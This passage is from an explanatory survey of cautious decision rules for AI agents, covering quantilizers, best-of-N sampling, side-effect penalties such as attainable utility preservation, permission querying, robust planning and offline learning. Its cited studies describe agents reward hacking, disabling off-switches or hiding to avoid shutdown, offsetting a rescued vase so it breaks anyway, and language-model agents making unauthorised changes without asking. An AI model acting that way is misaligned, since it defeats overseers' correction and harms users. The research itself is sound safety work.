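Some critics regard a quantilizer as merely an optimiser that can convey only a limited amount of information. In a long list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in 1,024 belongs to the top 1/1,024, so an optimiser can usually find one near the start and identify it with little more than ten bits. Conversely, if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, the best ten-bit plan has a probability of roughly 1/1,024, so a quantilizer with a similar q does about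 as well. Someone who wouldn't trust a powerful optimiser with a ten-bit message should therefore not trust the quantilizer either.

The equivalence seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow for every base distribution. Using ten bits to select one of 1,024 plans written by competent staff is much less dangerous than using them to select one of 1,024 arbitrary computer programs. The objection is much stronger when the agent has to do something people could hardly ever do. If people would find a suitable plan once in a billion attempts, q must be about one in a billion, and the limit on hidden cost is then about a billion times k.

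MIRI discusses the related worry that an agent that aims only for a fairly good result might get it by building a full optimiser. A quantilizer probably won't do this if people in its position rarely would, but this protection also weakens as q gets smaller.

### Choosing the best of several samples

Developers of language models already use a method that resembles quantilizing, called best-of-N sampling. The model generates N responses, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A response can win only if it appears among the N, so this method makes it at most N times as likely as it was originally. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most Nk.

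With the 100 actions and k = 1, best-of-N does best with 9 samples, which guarantees 81.8, compared with 86.4 for the quantilizer. Best-of-N takes the top action more often than the others near the top, which lowers its value in the worst case. With 100 samples, the guarantee falls to 36.0.

Drawing more samples increases the possible harm much faster than the benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses responses whose true quality is normally distributed. Even a perfect judge choosing among N of them gains, on average, at most √(2 log N) standard deviations over a typical response. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this limit from about 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations, while the limit on hidden harm becomes 100 times as large.

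Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study reward models whose errors may go in either direction, and assume that the mean squared error over the base model's responses is at most ε². They measure regret against a chosen comparison policy. If that policy always gives one particular response, its coverage is 1 divided by the base model's probability of that response. They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ε/4 times the square root of the coverage. For example, if the response has a 1% chance and ε is 0.05, no method can guarantee a regret below 0.125 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

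Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a certain point, and they propose a pessimistic method that does not. A quantilizer raises the probabilities of all the actions it keeps by the same factor, apart from any at the cut-off. The pessimistic method raises them more for responses with higher scores, which suits a limit on squared error because a very large error on any one response uses up much of the allowance. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while that of the pessimistic method levelled off. The pessimistic method therefore guards against low value by staying near the base model, but Huang and colleagues prove a bound on its regret.

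*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts best-of-N by tuning how strongly the reward model influences the choice, which worked better than ordinary best-of-N in its experiments. Neither method can help much if the reward model is badly wrong about common responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with an exact calculation for five possible outputs. With one flawed score, gradually stronger optimisation first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to about 0.40. With another, whose errors lay close to the base distribution, both gradual optimisation and selection among samples lowered the true reward from the start, which in a quantilizer's terms means that k was too large for anything but imitation.

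### How much optimisation is safe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason to limit optimisation. It considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises an imperfect reward function over outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, a reward function that keeps such an agent safe must contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. Any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, so the function must identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can attain at least one.

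They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer can supply, some reward function containing no more than that information, optimised to some limited degree, does better on average than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof requires that the candidates for that best policy sometimes differ in true performance. It doesn't show how much optimisation is right.

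The limit in their model is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choices move from a starting distribution. Developers often use the same kind of penalty to train language models. It doesn't produce the maximin policy for Taylor's problem, but it comes fairly close. With the 100 actions and k = 1, the best policy of this form makes each action about 10% less likely than the one scoring a point higher, and guarantees 81.0.

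Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, argue that their results favour designs such as quantilizers. They prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, fully optimising a goal that is wrong about a single state can produce the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The agent's goal matches these values except that it gives the crash a value of 1, so an optimiser crashes the trains.

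Whether a quantilizer would do better depends on the base distribution. If it draws from the top half of four equally likely settings, it crashes the trains half the time and averages 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 from choosing among all four at random. But if the base distribution comes from signallers who cause a crash 1% of the time and choose each of the other settings 33% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.34 crashes the trains about 3% of the time and averages 0.87, compared with 0.66 for copying the signallers. Most railways would find it hard to accept three times as many crashes, even for that gain in average value.

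## What loss does a penalty on side effects guard against?

A penalty on side effects limits how far an agent departs from what would have happened if it had done nothing, whereas a quantilizer limits how far it departs from what people do. The agent still pursues its task but loses some reward whenever it changes the world in other ways. Designers want this penalty because they can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room probably won't think to mention the vase in its way.

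### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats goal-setting as a process in which designers write a reward function, see what the agent does, correct the function and try again. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little lasting harm, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the damage remains after the designers have corrected its goal. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has told it what that goal is.

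They call their method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random reward functions and don't have to include the right goal. For each one, the agent estimates its attainable value, meaning the most it could achieve if it pursued that goal from then on. It compares the attainable value after a proposed action with the attainable value after a no-op, an action that does nothing:

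penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,no-op) |

scale = Σ Qᵢ(s,no-op)

adjusted reward = task reward − λ · penalty / scale

Here Qᵢ(s,a) is the attainable value for auxiliary goal i if the agent first takes action a in state s, and λ is the penalty weight. The vertical bars mean that an increase counts as much as a decrease.

Suppose a shortcut earns 5. If the agent does nothing, it could still achieve 10 under one auxiliary goal and 4 under another. After the shortcut, it could achieve 2 and 6 respectively. The penalty is 8 + 2 = 10 and the scale is 14, so the adjusted reward is 5 − 10λ/14. If doing nothing earns 0, the agent takes the shortcut only if λ is below 7.

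Dividing by the scale cancels a change of unit that all the auxiliary goals share, but the limit on λ still depends on where their zero is set. Adding 10 to every attainable value would raise the limit from 7 to 17. The designer can avoid this by using the penalty for some mild action as the scale.

AUP generalises an earlier measure called relative reachability. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) score how easily the agent could still reach each possible state of the world, from 1 for its current state to 0 for a state it can never reach. The penalty is the average fall in these scores compared with a baseline state. AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state is much the same, except that relative reachability ignores increases. Ignoring the increase in the shortcut example reduces the penalty to 8, so the agent takes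 the shortcut if λ is below 8.75.

### A loss compared with doing nothing

If people later correct the agent's goal to goal i, the loss from having acted is the attainable value for goal i after the no-op minus the attainable value after the action. The shortcut loses 8 if the first auxiliary goal turns out to be right, and gains 2 if the second does. There are several ways to turn these two numbers into one penalty:

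| Way of combining the changes | Result for the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Largest loss | 8 |
| Average change in either direction (AUP, before scaling) | 5 |
| Average of the decreases only | 4 |
| Average loss, with gains subtracted | 3 |

Turner and colleagues say that the agent should minimise regret over the rounds of correction, but AUP isn't a minimax regret rule. It compares the action with doing nothing, which is the worse choice under the second goal, rather than with the best available option. Safe policy improvement, for agents that learn from recorded data, also uses a baseline as its reference point. But AUP doesn't take a worst case, so it isn't baseline-relative pessimism either.

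If the shortcut's 5 is worth having whichever goal is right, the values under the two goals are 7 and 11 for the shortcut, and 10 and 4 for inaction. Maximin value selects the shortcut because its lowest value is 7, compared with 4 for inaction. Minimax regret also selects the shortcut because its largest regret is 3, compared with 7 for inaction. Baseline-relative pessimism selects inaction because the shortcut could leave the agent 3 worse off. But if a correction would show that the 5 was worthless, the shortcut's values are 2 and 6, and all three rules select inaction. This fits Turner and colleagues' loose interpretation of λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

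The reason to penalise increases in attainable value, even though nobody minds if the agent becomes better at pursuing the right goal, is that the designers must also be able to correct it. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its designers raises its attainable value for almost every goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not penalise hiding. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases can also get in the way of changes that people want.

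Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe a game that a penalty of this sort solves exactly. The agent starts with a probability distribution over goals, and at each step it has a probability p of learning the true one. Until then, its best policy maximises

(average reward over the goals) − p/(1 − p) · (average loss in attainable value compared with doing nothing)

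The weight on the loss is about 0.11 if p is 0.1 and 1 if p is 0.5, so an agent that expects an early correction should be more careful to preserve its options. The average here subtracts gains from losses, as in the last row of the table.

In this formula, "doing nothing" means doing nothing from the start. What the agent could have achieved that way doesn't depend on what it actually does, so the baseline can't affect which policy is best. Any other such baseline would give the same answer, for the same reason that minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected value. The choice of baseline matters when the designer penalises increases in what the agent can achieve, ignores them, takes a worst case, or resets the comparison at every step. Turner and colleagues concede that choosing among these designs remains "more of an art than a science".

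### Why not guard against the worst goal?

A more cautious designer might want to penalise the largest loss under any goal. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a limit on this loss for goals that give a reward between 0 and 1 per step. If the agent can make a move within k steps and undo it within k steps, no goal's attainable value changes by more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.996, this limit is 1 for a move that takes one step to undo and about 9.8 for one that takes ten. For a move that the agent can never undo, the loss can approach 250.

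The set contains so many goals that one of them always rewards exactly the state that an irreversible action rules out. Outside a simulation, almost every action rules out some state, even if it only scuffs the floor or uses electricity. An agent that guarded against the largest loss compared with inaction would therefore do almost nothing. Minimax regret over the same goals wouldn't help much, because another goal rewards exactly what the action would bring about. Doing nothing therefore has a large regret too, and the rule gives little basis for choosing between the options.

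Krakovna and colleagues show that a penalty of this kind can also make an agent reckless. Their unreachability measure penalises an agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. In one test, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. It could push the box sideways, where it could still move it, or take a shorter route that jammed the box permanently in a corner. Either way, the agent ended up on the other side of the box and couldn't restore the exact starting position. Both routes therefore had the same penalty, so the agent took the shorter one.

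Averaging over goals or states solves this problem, because jamming the box puts more states out of reach than pushing it sideways. But an average gives little weight to a large loss under a single goal. Suppose the designer adds 98 auxiliary goals to the shortcut example, each with an attainable value of 7 that the shortcut doesn't affect. The penalty is still 10, but the scale rises to 700, so the agent takes the shortcut at any λ below 350. If the first goal is the right one, the loss is still 8.

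AUP therefore relies on attainable values tending to rise and fall together. This is plausible for a broken machine, which hinders every goal that needs the machine. It is less plausible for something like a family photograph, which matters a great deal to people but is useless for most random goals. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but then the designer has to find out which states people value.

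### How heavy should the penalty be?

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent could jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to be destroyed, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. It earned 1 for finishing the task and lost 2 for the side effect, but it never observed the loss.

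With a weight λ above 1, the agent never finished a task by reaching the goal square. Reaching that square ended the episode and reduced every attainable value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the adjusted reward was 1 − λ. With small weights, the agent began to jam the crate again. At weights in between, it usually finished the task without the side effect, and five random auxiliary goals were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This seems sensible, but it works only if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour does. In the shortcut example, the agent does nothing until λ falls below 7, and then it takes the shortcut.

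*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) removes the need to choose a weight by ranking caution about irreversible effects above the task. It ranks obeying people and preserving their access to the off-switch higher still. An agent that ranked AUP's penalty above the task would refuse the shortcut however much reward it brought, which is the same as giving the penalty an infinite weight.

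Larger tests used *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells and has a side effect if it disturbs green ones. Turner and colleagues gave AUP a single auxiliary goal, which they generated automatically from random exploration. Across four tasks, AUP caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of the side effects of an ordinary agent, and it earned less than that agent in only one task.

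These results are encouraging for a method that doesn't know which cells matter. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they were trained on, and using more than two auxiliary goals made the results worse, which they couldn't explain. The agent's behavior was again sensitive to the penalty's weight, which they normally raised to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

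In Turner and colleagues' 2022 tests, the designers revealed the true goal after ten steps. Across 1,000 random goals, AUP did better than an ordinary agent on 78% in the crate world but only 49% in the world with the person. Its average advantage was positive in both worlds because it sometimes won by a lot. AUP therefore doesn't protect every goal, and in the second world the typical goal gained nothing. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and doesn't claim to have a method that reliably stops agents from seeking power.

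### What counts as doing nothing?

If the penalty uses the obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent starts, the agent will interfere with changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

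A second possibility is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere but creates a problem called offsetting. An agent might earn a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken. Because the intact vase differs from the baseline, it is penalized, and the agent can avoid the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

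AUP's "stepwise inaction" baseline instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase, and doing nothing afterwards brings no further penalty. The table shows which versions got the best possible result in each of the five grid worlds.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
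| AUP, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The AUP agents in the table could predict several steps ahead with a perfect model. A version that compared only the next step failed the off-switch test. If shutdown is two steps away, the agent can wait one step and still disable the switch, so waiting seems to lose very little. For an auxiliary goal that rewards staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is then 1 instead of 250.

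A more basic weakness of stepwise inaction is that it doesn't penalize damage that doing nothing would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Likewise, if waiting until morning meant losing all the data, the server agent could delete the data itself without penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but a designer who has to specify such a default for every task is back to listing what the agent should do.

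Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, add that these penalties may punish good side effects along with bad ones. They instead have the agent learn from feedback which effects people dislike, then reduce those effects as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of task reward. For example, a user may prefer a dirty rug to a robot that takes ten times as long to keep it clean. A limit on lost reward is easier for the designer to understand than λ, but the agent may have to cause some harm before it learns that anyone minds.

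### Asking before changing anything

An agent can avoid some guesswork about side effects by asking the user. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of the agent's surroundings, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, into three groups. The agent knows that it may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It doesn't know about the rest, so it treats them as locked. This assumes the worst case, in which the user would object to a change in any of them. The agent can still act as long as some workable plan changes only free features.

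The agent may then ask one question about a limited number of unknown features. Maximin value gives it no reason to ask, because in the worst case the user refuses permission for everything. Savage criticised the same indifference to information in the ladder example. Zhang and colleagues therefore use minimax regret to choose the question. For each question, the agent finds the set of permissions under which that question would fall furthest short of the best alternative, and it picks the question whose largest shortfall is smallest.

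Suppose a robot knows a permitted route that takes 10 minutes. Crossing a carpet would cut this to 4 minutes and opening a door would cut it to 6, but the robot may ask the user about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most 4 minutes, which happens when the user says no but would have allowed the door. Asking about the door could lose it 6 minutes, if the user says no but would have allowed the carpet, so it asks about the carpet.

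Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler method that built its question greedily did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but did worse when there were many relevant carpets. The minimax regret questions also had lower expected regret when the user had a fixed probability of saying yes, unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

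The agent in these tests always had a permitted route at the start. Without one, it could stay where it is, which Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) call "trivially safe" but unsatisfactory in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. They let the agent ask about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists. Here they assign each feature a probability of being free and try to minimise the expected number of questions. In their example, one route needs features 1 and 2 to be free, and another needs features 1 and 3. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free, and the others have a 60% chance each. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because both routes are ruled out if it isn't free. Always asking about the remaining feature most likely to be free takes 2.24.

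### Side effects of language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar standard of permission to language models that use software tools. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specified which changes the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

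In many of these failures, the agent should have checked with the user before acting. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan when there are two such emails. The models were instructed to ask if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks they acted without asking first. Without those tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change falls to 4.1%. The test counts unauthorised changes without weighing their harm, so a needless comment on a ticket counts as much as cancelling a series of meetings. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also found that asking is hard to teach, as none of its trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant in tasks held back from training.

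A test that looks only for unauthorised changes can also miss a loss of options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies cases where merely reading something prevents the agent from making a change it needs to make later. An AUP penalty should in principle apply in these cases, because the agent can achieve less after reading.

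## Which rule plans better with an uncertain model of the world?

An agent with a well-stated goal can still do harm if it plans many steps ahead with a wrong model of the world, because small errors add up. A model learned from limited data is likely to have some of these errors. Planning for the worst case over a set of models is an old remedy, but the choice between minimax regret and maximin value then affects how hard the plan is to compute as well as how cautious it is.

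### The robust Markov decision process

In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how an agent can plan step by step for the worst model in a set. Their framework, the robust Markov decision process, is the usual form of maximin value in safe reinforcement learning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent knows the transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action in each state leads to each next state. In a robust one, it knows only a set that contains them, and each complete list of transition probabilities P in the set serves as θ. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how a designer can build the set by estimating each probability from past transitions and including every value within a margin of error. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy has at least a 95% chance of doing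 no worse than its worst-case value over the set.

In general, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. The problem is hard because the worst transition probabilities at one state may be incompatible with the worst ones at another, so the planner has to compare whole models.

Most methods avoid this by assuming that the uncertainty is independent between states, a property known as rectangularity. Any transition probabilities that are possible at one state can then occur together with any that are possible at another. The planner can find the worst case for each state separately, using a recursion:

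worst-case value of a state = maximum over actions of the minimum over P of [reward + γ · average worst-case value of the next state]

Grand-Clément explains why this works by imagining an adversary who picks the model. Ordinary planning is easy because an agent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. Independence across states gives the adversary the same freedom, so finding the worst model becomes an ordinary planning problem.

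### Two roads, one of them icy

Suppose a driver must cross two roads to reach a town. Exactly one of them is icy, but the driver doesn't know which. Crossing the icy road loses the driver 4 points, crossing the clear road loses none, and staying at home loses 5. The trip loses 4 points whichever road is icy, so the driver should go under either rule.

If the planner assumes the roads are independent, the adversary can set each one to its worst case, which costs 4, so the trip seems to cost 8 and the driver stays at home. The guarantee is still valid, because the enlarged set includes both real possibilities, but it is far too pessimistic. The error grows with the number of roads. With ten roads, one of them icy, the trip would still cost 4 but would seem to cost 40.

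Besides a world with two icy roads, the assumption adds one with no ice at all, and this matters for regret.

| World | Cost of trip | Cost of staying | Regret of trip | Regret of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One road icy (real) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both icy (impossible) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither icy (impossible) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The largest regrets are 3 for the trip and 5 for staying, so a driver who follows minimax regret takes the trip, even with the enlarged set. This is partly luck, because the two impossible worlds happen to balance. With three roads, one of them icy, the largest regrets would be 7 for the trip and 5 for staying, so this driver would stay home too.

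The assumption also discards information. A driver who meets ice on the first road knows that the second is clear, but the planner can't use this. One solution is to add "has already met ice" to the description of the state. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) note that this greatly enlarges the problem even with a modest number of possible models.

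Memory can help in robust planning, as one of Grand-Clément's examples shows. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one model only the first action earns a reward, and under the other only the second does. An agent without memory can do no better than choose at random, which earns the reward half the time. An agent with memory chooses at random once and then sticks with whichever action works. But if the set of possible models also includes one in which both actions work half the time, memory no longer improves the reward the agent can guarantee.

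Some researchers have recently tried to reduce the pessimism while keeping the problem tractable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result doesn't apply to certain sets that limit the model's total error, and gives methods for evaluating policies on them. Such a limit is closer to what the driver knows, that only one road in total is icy.

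*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) keeps the independence assumption but, among policies with the same worst-case value, chooses one that also does as well as possible under some less adverse model. This takes little more computation than ordinary robust planning. It would not help the driver, though, because the trip and staying at home have different apparent worst-case costs (8 and 5).

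### Planning for the smallest regret

Xu and Mannor's *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009) applied minimax regret to planning with unknown rewards. The same rule works for unknown transition probabilities if the planner calculates regret under each transition model P in the uncertainty set.

The usual recursion doesn't work for minimax regret, even with independent uncertainty. Regret is measured against the best achievable value, which depends on the whole model, including states the agent's own policy never visits. A change to the model that makes the agent's first step look bad may make its second step look good, so the planner can't add up the worst case for each step.

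In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues replace regret with the difference between an action's immediate reward and the best immediate reward available in the same state. Unlike regret itself, the sum of these differences can be computed recursively, one step at a time. But it can be misleading, because the action with the best immediate reward may lead to a state where later rewards are low.

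Rigter and colleagues instead split the true regret into steps. Under any single model, with costs in place of rewards,

regret from a state = [cost of the action + best achievable cost from the next state − best achievable cost from this state] + regret from the next state

averaged over the possible next states. The expression in brackets is what the action itself wastes. Their algorithm first solves each model separately to find the best achievable costs. It then works through the states, letting an adversary pick the model with the largest regret at each one, and repeats until the numbers settle. The method applies to tasks where the agent eventually reaches a goal state.

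The argument that the algorithm is exact if the uncertainty is independent seems to have a gap. Suppose a driver can stay at home and lose either 1 or 4 points, or go to a junction and lose none. From there, the driver loses 0 points on the main road if it is clear and 8 if it is icy, but always loses 3 on a detour. The loss from staying at home does not depend on the ice, so the uncertainty is independent.

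The largest regrets are 4 for staying at home, 3 for the detour and 7 for the main road, so the driver should take the detour. In the recursion, the detour wastes 3 if the main road is clear, and going to the junction wastes 2 if the main road is icy and staying at home would have cost 1. The recursion adds these to get 5, which is more than 4, so the driver stays at home. But the adversary has used a different model for each step, and the main road can't be both clear and icy.

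Probably no efficient method can compute regret exactly in every case. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that under standard assumptions about computation, just checking whether a given policy's regret stays below some limit is intractable in general. This is true even when the uncertainty is independent and the agent never returns to a state. Maximin value therefore has a practical advantage, because it is easy to compute when the uncertainty is independent.

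### How well does regret planning work?

When the uncertainty is not independent, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the model only every n steps. A larger n brings the calculation closer to true regret but takes longer. They tested this on three kinds of problem: crossing a disaster area with obstacles in uncertain places, steering an underwater glider through uncertain currents, and treating patients who may respond differently to each treatment. For each problem, they divided every method's largest regret by the worst method's largest regret, so lower scores are better.

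With n = 3, the regret planner averaged 0.30 in the disaster area and 0.50 with both the glider and the patients. The worst-case-value planner scored between 0.55 and 0.70 in all three (lower is better). The regret planner also did better on models that neither method had planned for, although its lead with the glider and the patients was small.

However, the test measured what the regret planner was trying to minimise. Somebody who wanted a guaranteed maximum cost would also need to see the worst costs. Much of the improvement also came from restricting the adversary. When the adversary could change the model at every step, the regret planner scored between 0.57 and 0.60, about the same as the worst-case-value planner. The worst-case-value planner also faced an adversary that could do this, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the independence assumption.

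*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* proves that minimising the largest regret over a finite list of models is NP-hard when the policy must be deterministic and memoryless. It also gives an exact method that searches the policies and discards groups that can't beat the best one found so far. Within five minutes, this method found a policy and proved it optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method.

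The shortcuts sometimes did badly in the same tests. On one disaster-rescue problem, the largest regret was 0.34 for the exact method, 0.57 for Rigter and colleagues' three-step method and 0.87 for the substitute based on immediate rewards. On a taxi problem, the three-step method had a regret of 38.9, compared with 12.5 for the exact method and 21.3 for the best of the policies designed for a single model. An agent that uses a shortcut for minimax regret may therefore have a largest regret well above the minimum.

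Preparing several policies can help more than improving one. In tests that assumed the agent learns the true model just before it acts, adding a second policy eliminated regret in two of the environments and reduced it substantially in the others. Engelen and colleagues consider an agent that must infer from its observations which policy to use. In their example, a motor slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1. A single setting can have regret as high as 1/4, but the best of three prepared settings has regret of at most 1/16, excluding whatever the agent loses while finding the right setting.

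### Percentiles and caps on expected cost

A designer who has probabilities for the models can compromise by ignoring a small share of the worst ones. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* studies such rules. For example, the agent might maximise the value it has a 95% chance of achieving or exceeding, given its uncertainty about the model. Some versions can be solved efficiently, but others are highly intractable.

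Raising the confidence level doesn't reliably make this agent more careful, as was also true of the agent that considered only its most probable models. A percentile also doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. If the hopeless hypothesis in the server example has a probability of 1%, an agent that uses the 95% level makes the same choice whether the loss under that hypothesis is 50 or 50 million.

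Much of safe reinforcement learning uses constrained Markov decision processes rather than maximin value or minimax regret. The agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected amount of some harm, such as the number of collisions, below a cap. Suppose the server agent gives the hazardous hypothesis a probability of 10% and the benign one 90%, and must keep its expected loss below 0.5. The expected losses are 0 for Wait, 0.2 for Modest, 1 for Bold and 4 for Gamble. If the agent can't randomise, it chooses Modest, and it would still do so if Gamble were removed from the menu.

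If the agent can randomise, the cap lets it choose Gamble about 8% of the time and Modest otherwise. A cap on the average can still allow a small chance of a very large loss. Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to expected-cost caps because they don't strictly limit how often the agent exceeds the permitted cost, so they cap the probability of exceeding it instead. During training, the agent receives a penalty that grows while it breaks the limit and shrinks once it complies. In three simulated robot tasks, their method met the limit and earned more reward than competing methods.

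But capping the probability of a loss doesn't limit its size. If the server agent may lose more than 5 at most 5% of the time, it can choose Gamble half the time, because it then loses 40 with a probability of exactly 5%. The cap on expected loss allowed it to choose Gamble only 8% of the time. A designer worried about very large losses would probably want both limits.

Neither limit deals with errors in the model unless the agent must satisfy it under every model in a set. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that deciding whether any policy can satisfy a limit under every model is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty about transitions is independent. So the independence assumption that makes maximin value easy to compute is not enough to keep the problem easy once the designer adds caps on cost.

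### What can random problems show?

On Anderson and Zachary's small random problems, which might be a fairer test than a few chosen examples, minimax regret had an average cost about 4% lower than minimising the worst cost.

Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020) ran a larger comparison in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*. They treated each rule as a trait that might spread through a population if it earned more than its rivals. They generated games with 2 to 15 actions and random payoffs between 0 and 50 or 0 and 100. Each player had the same two, three or seven candidate probability distributions for the opponent's action. One type of player averaged these distributions and maximised expected value, another maximised the lowest expected value, and two minimised different forms of regret. Each run had 10,000 games.

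Averaging usually did best when there were many actions, and maximin value usually did worst. The differences were often small. In one run, against the same type of opponent, the average payoffs were 32.4 for averaging, 32.2 for minimax regret as defined here and 31.8 for maximin value. With two or three actions, regret rules sometimes matched or slightly beat averaging.

Galeazzi and Galeazzi also tested decisions without an opponent. When the true distribution was one of the candidates or a mixture of them, minimax regret came second to averaging. Otherwise, the results were similar to those from the games, where minimax regret sometimes did worse than maximin value when there were many actions and candidates. This is a reason to be cautious about using minimax regret when the candidates may not include the true distribution.

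These simulations are good evidence that maximin value performs somewhat worse on average on ordinary problems. They provide very little evidence about catastrophes, because every payoff came from a narrow range. In Anderson and Zachary's comparison, minimax regret has an average advantage of 0.0143 per problem. If minimax regret led to an extra loss of more than 14,300 in one problem in a million, maximin value would have the better average. A simulation of 10,000 problems would have a 99% chance of including no such problem.

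The same calculation could count against maximin value, which chose Bold when the hopeless hypothesis was in the set. A simulation could include rare disasters, but which rule did better would then depend on how often the disasters occurred and which options caused them. The designer would have to choose those frequencies, which are the probabilities that both rules were meant to work without.

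## How should an agent that learns only from recorded data be cautious?

The planners in the previous section started with a set of possible models. An agent that learns from records has to build that set itself, and the records usually cover some actions far better than others. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past states, actions and rewards, and can't try anything out before the policy is put to use. This suits fields such as medicine and driving, where records are plentiful but experiments could hurt somebody. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the records, such as the habits of a hospital's doctors, and it usually serves as the baseline.

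### Why lucky estimates win

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows why an agent can go wrong by choosing the action with the highest estimated value, even when it makes only one decision. The agent estimates each action's value by averaging the recorded rewards for that action. If single rewards have a variance of 1, the average of N of them has a variance of 1/N. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one tends to belong to an action with few records whose rewards happened to be high.

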